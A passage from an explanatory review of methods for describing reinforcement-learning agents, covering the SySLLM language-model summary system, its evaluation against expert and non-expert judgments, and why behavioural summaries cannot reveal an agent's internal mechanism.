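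An agent might fetch the key first when the maze walls are red and the explosive first when they are blue. Grouping states by completed events is still faithful, because wall colour doesn't affect which moves are possible. But the policy isn't uniform, because it makes different choices in two states from the same group. Researchers could test for this by taking pairs of states from one group and comparing what the policy does in each. For a large neural network, they could check only a sample of pairs. They would also need a looser version of the uniformity condition for policies that choose their actions at random, since Drexler and colleagues' policies either allow a transition or don't.

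### Testing descriptions on people

People are meant to read these descriptions, so some researchers test them on people. Admoni and colleagues did this with SySLLM, their system for writing summaries of agents. It works in three steps:

1. **Caption.** Handwritten rules turn each observation and action into text, such as "The agent is facing a locked door", followed by "move forward".
2. **Summarise.** A language model reads the captions together with a description of the task and writes a summary of the agent's behaviour. If there is too much text, it summarises parts of the record first and then summarises those summaries.
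3. **Choose.** The language model writes several candidates. A program converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks a candidate at a medium distance from the average of them all.

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) explain the last step in *SySLLM*, an earlier version of the work. They found that candidates close to the average tend to be general, while those far from it contain more details about particular situations, so they took the fifth closest of ten. This procedure doesn't check the summary against the trajectories, so if all ten candidates contain the same mistake, the chosen one will too.

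To measure the accuracy of SySLLM's summaries, Admoni and colleagues asked graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning to watch two minutes of video of each agent and write their own summaries. Annotators split all the summaries into single claims and compared them. Recall, the share of the experts' claims that also appeared in SySLLM's summary, averaged 0.840. Precision, the share of SySLLM's claims that the experts had made themselves or accepted when asked, averaged 0.839. Both measures counted a partial match as half. Every expert rejected SySLLM's claim that an agent frequently checks for walls in its path and on the squares next to it.

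These are good scores, but they measure agreement with experts who had seen only two minutes of play. The highest precision, 0.929, was for a Crafter agent that chose its actions at random. SySLLM's summary criticised this agent's "poor survival strategy" and its failure to learn from past mistakes. The agent had no strategy, but it did play badly, so it is easy to see why the experts agreed with the summary.

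The study with non-experts compared SySLLM's written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which shows important and varied moments from an agent's play. Each of the 192 participants watched a video of an agent and rated both kinds of summary. Most (75.5%) preferred the written one.

In another task, each participant saw only one kind of summary and had to pick the matching agent from three short videos. People did better than chance with both kinds, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. For an agent that could see only nearby squares, people who read the text were significantly more confident in their answers, but not significantly more accurate. That added confidence could do harm, because a developer may stop looking for other explanations.

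The identification task is a simple version of the comparison with other players, since a summary that only described the game would fit all three agents equally well. But one agent acted at random and another had a very narrow field of view, so they were fairly easy to tell apart. Choosing among agents that succeed equally often but use different strategies would be harder and more informative.

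### The same behaviour for different reasons

One participant in the SySLLM study wrote that an agent in the video seemed to turn random corners, and that the summary explained why. A summary of trajectories can identify the situations in which an agent turns, but it may not explain why the network outputs a turn in those situations.

If one network plans its route and another looks up stored moves, but both choose each action with the same probability after every possible history, no number of trajectories would reveal which is which. Moving the key in the maze wouldn't help, because the networks would still behave alike.

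Networks that behave alike only in the recorded episodes are easier to tell apart. Kim and colleagues show two of their Crafter agents choosing the same action in the same state, although they had learned different decision rules. Changing the state can reveal such a difference. For example, hiding the inventory on the maze's screen should affect an agent that reads the inventory but not one that remembers what it has collected.

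Behaviour can also make some mechanisms very unlikely. An agent that solves thousands of unfamiliar Sokoban puzzles almost certainly hasn't stored a move for every possible board, because there are far more boards than its network could store. But it could still be computing good moves in many different ways, and planning several steps ahead is only one of them.

Telling these apart requires changing the mechanism itself, as Foutter and colleagues require for the written reasoning of driving models. For an agent that produces no written reasoning, this means changing the numbers inside its network. To show that a Sokoban agent plans, a researcher has to find the plan in the network, replace it with a different one, and see whether the agent follows the new plan.
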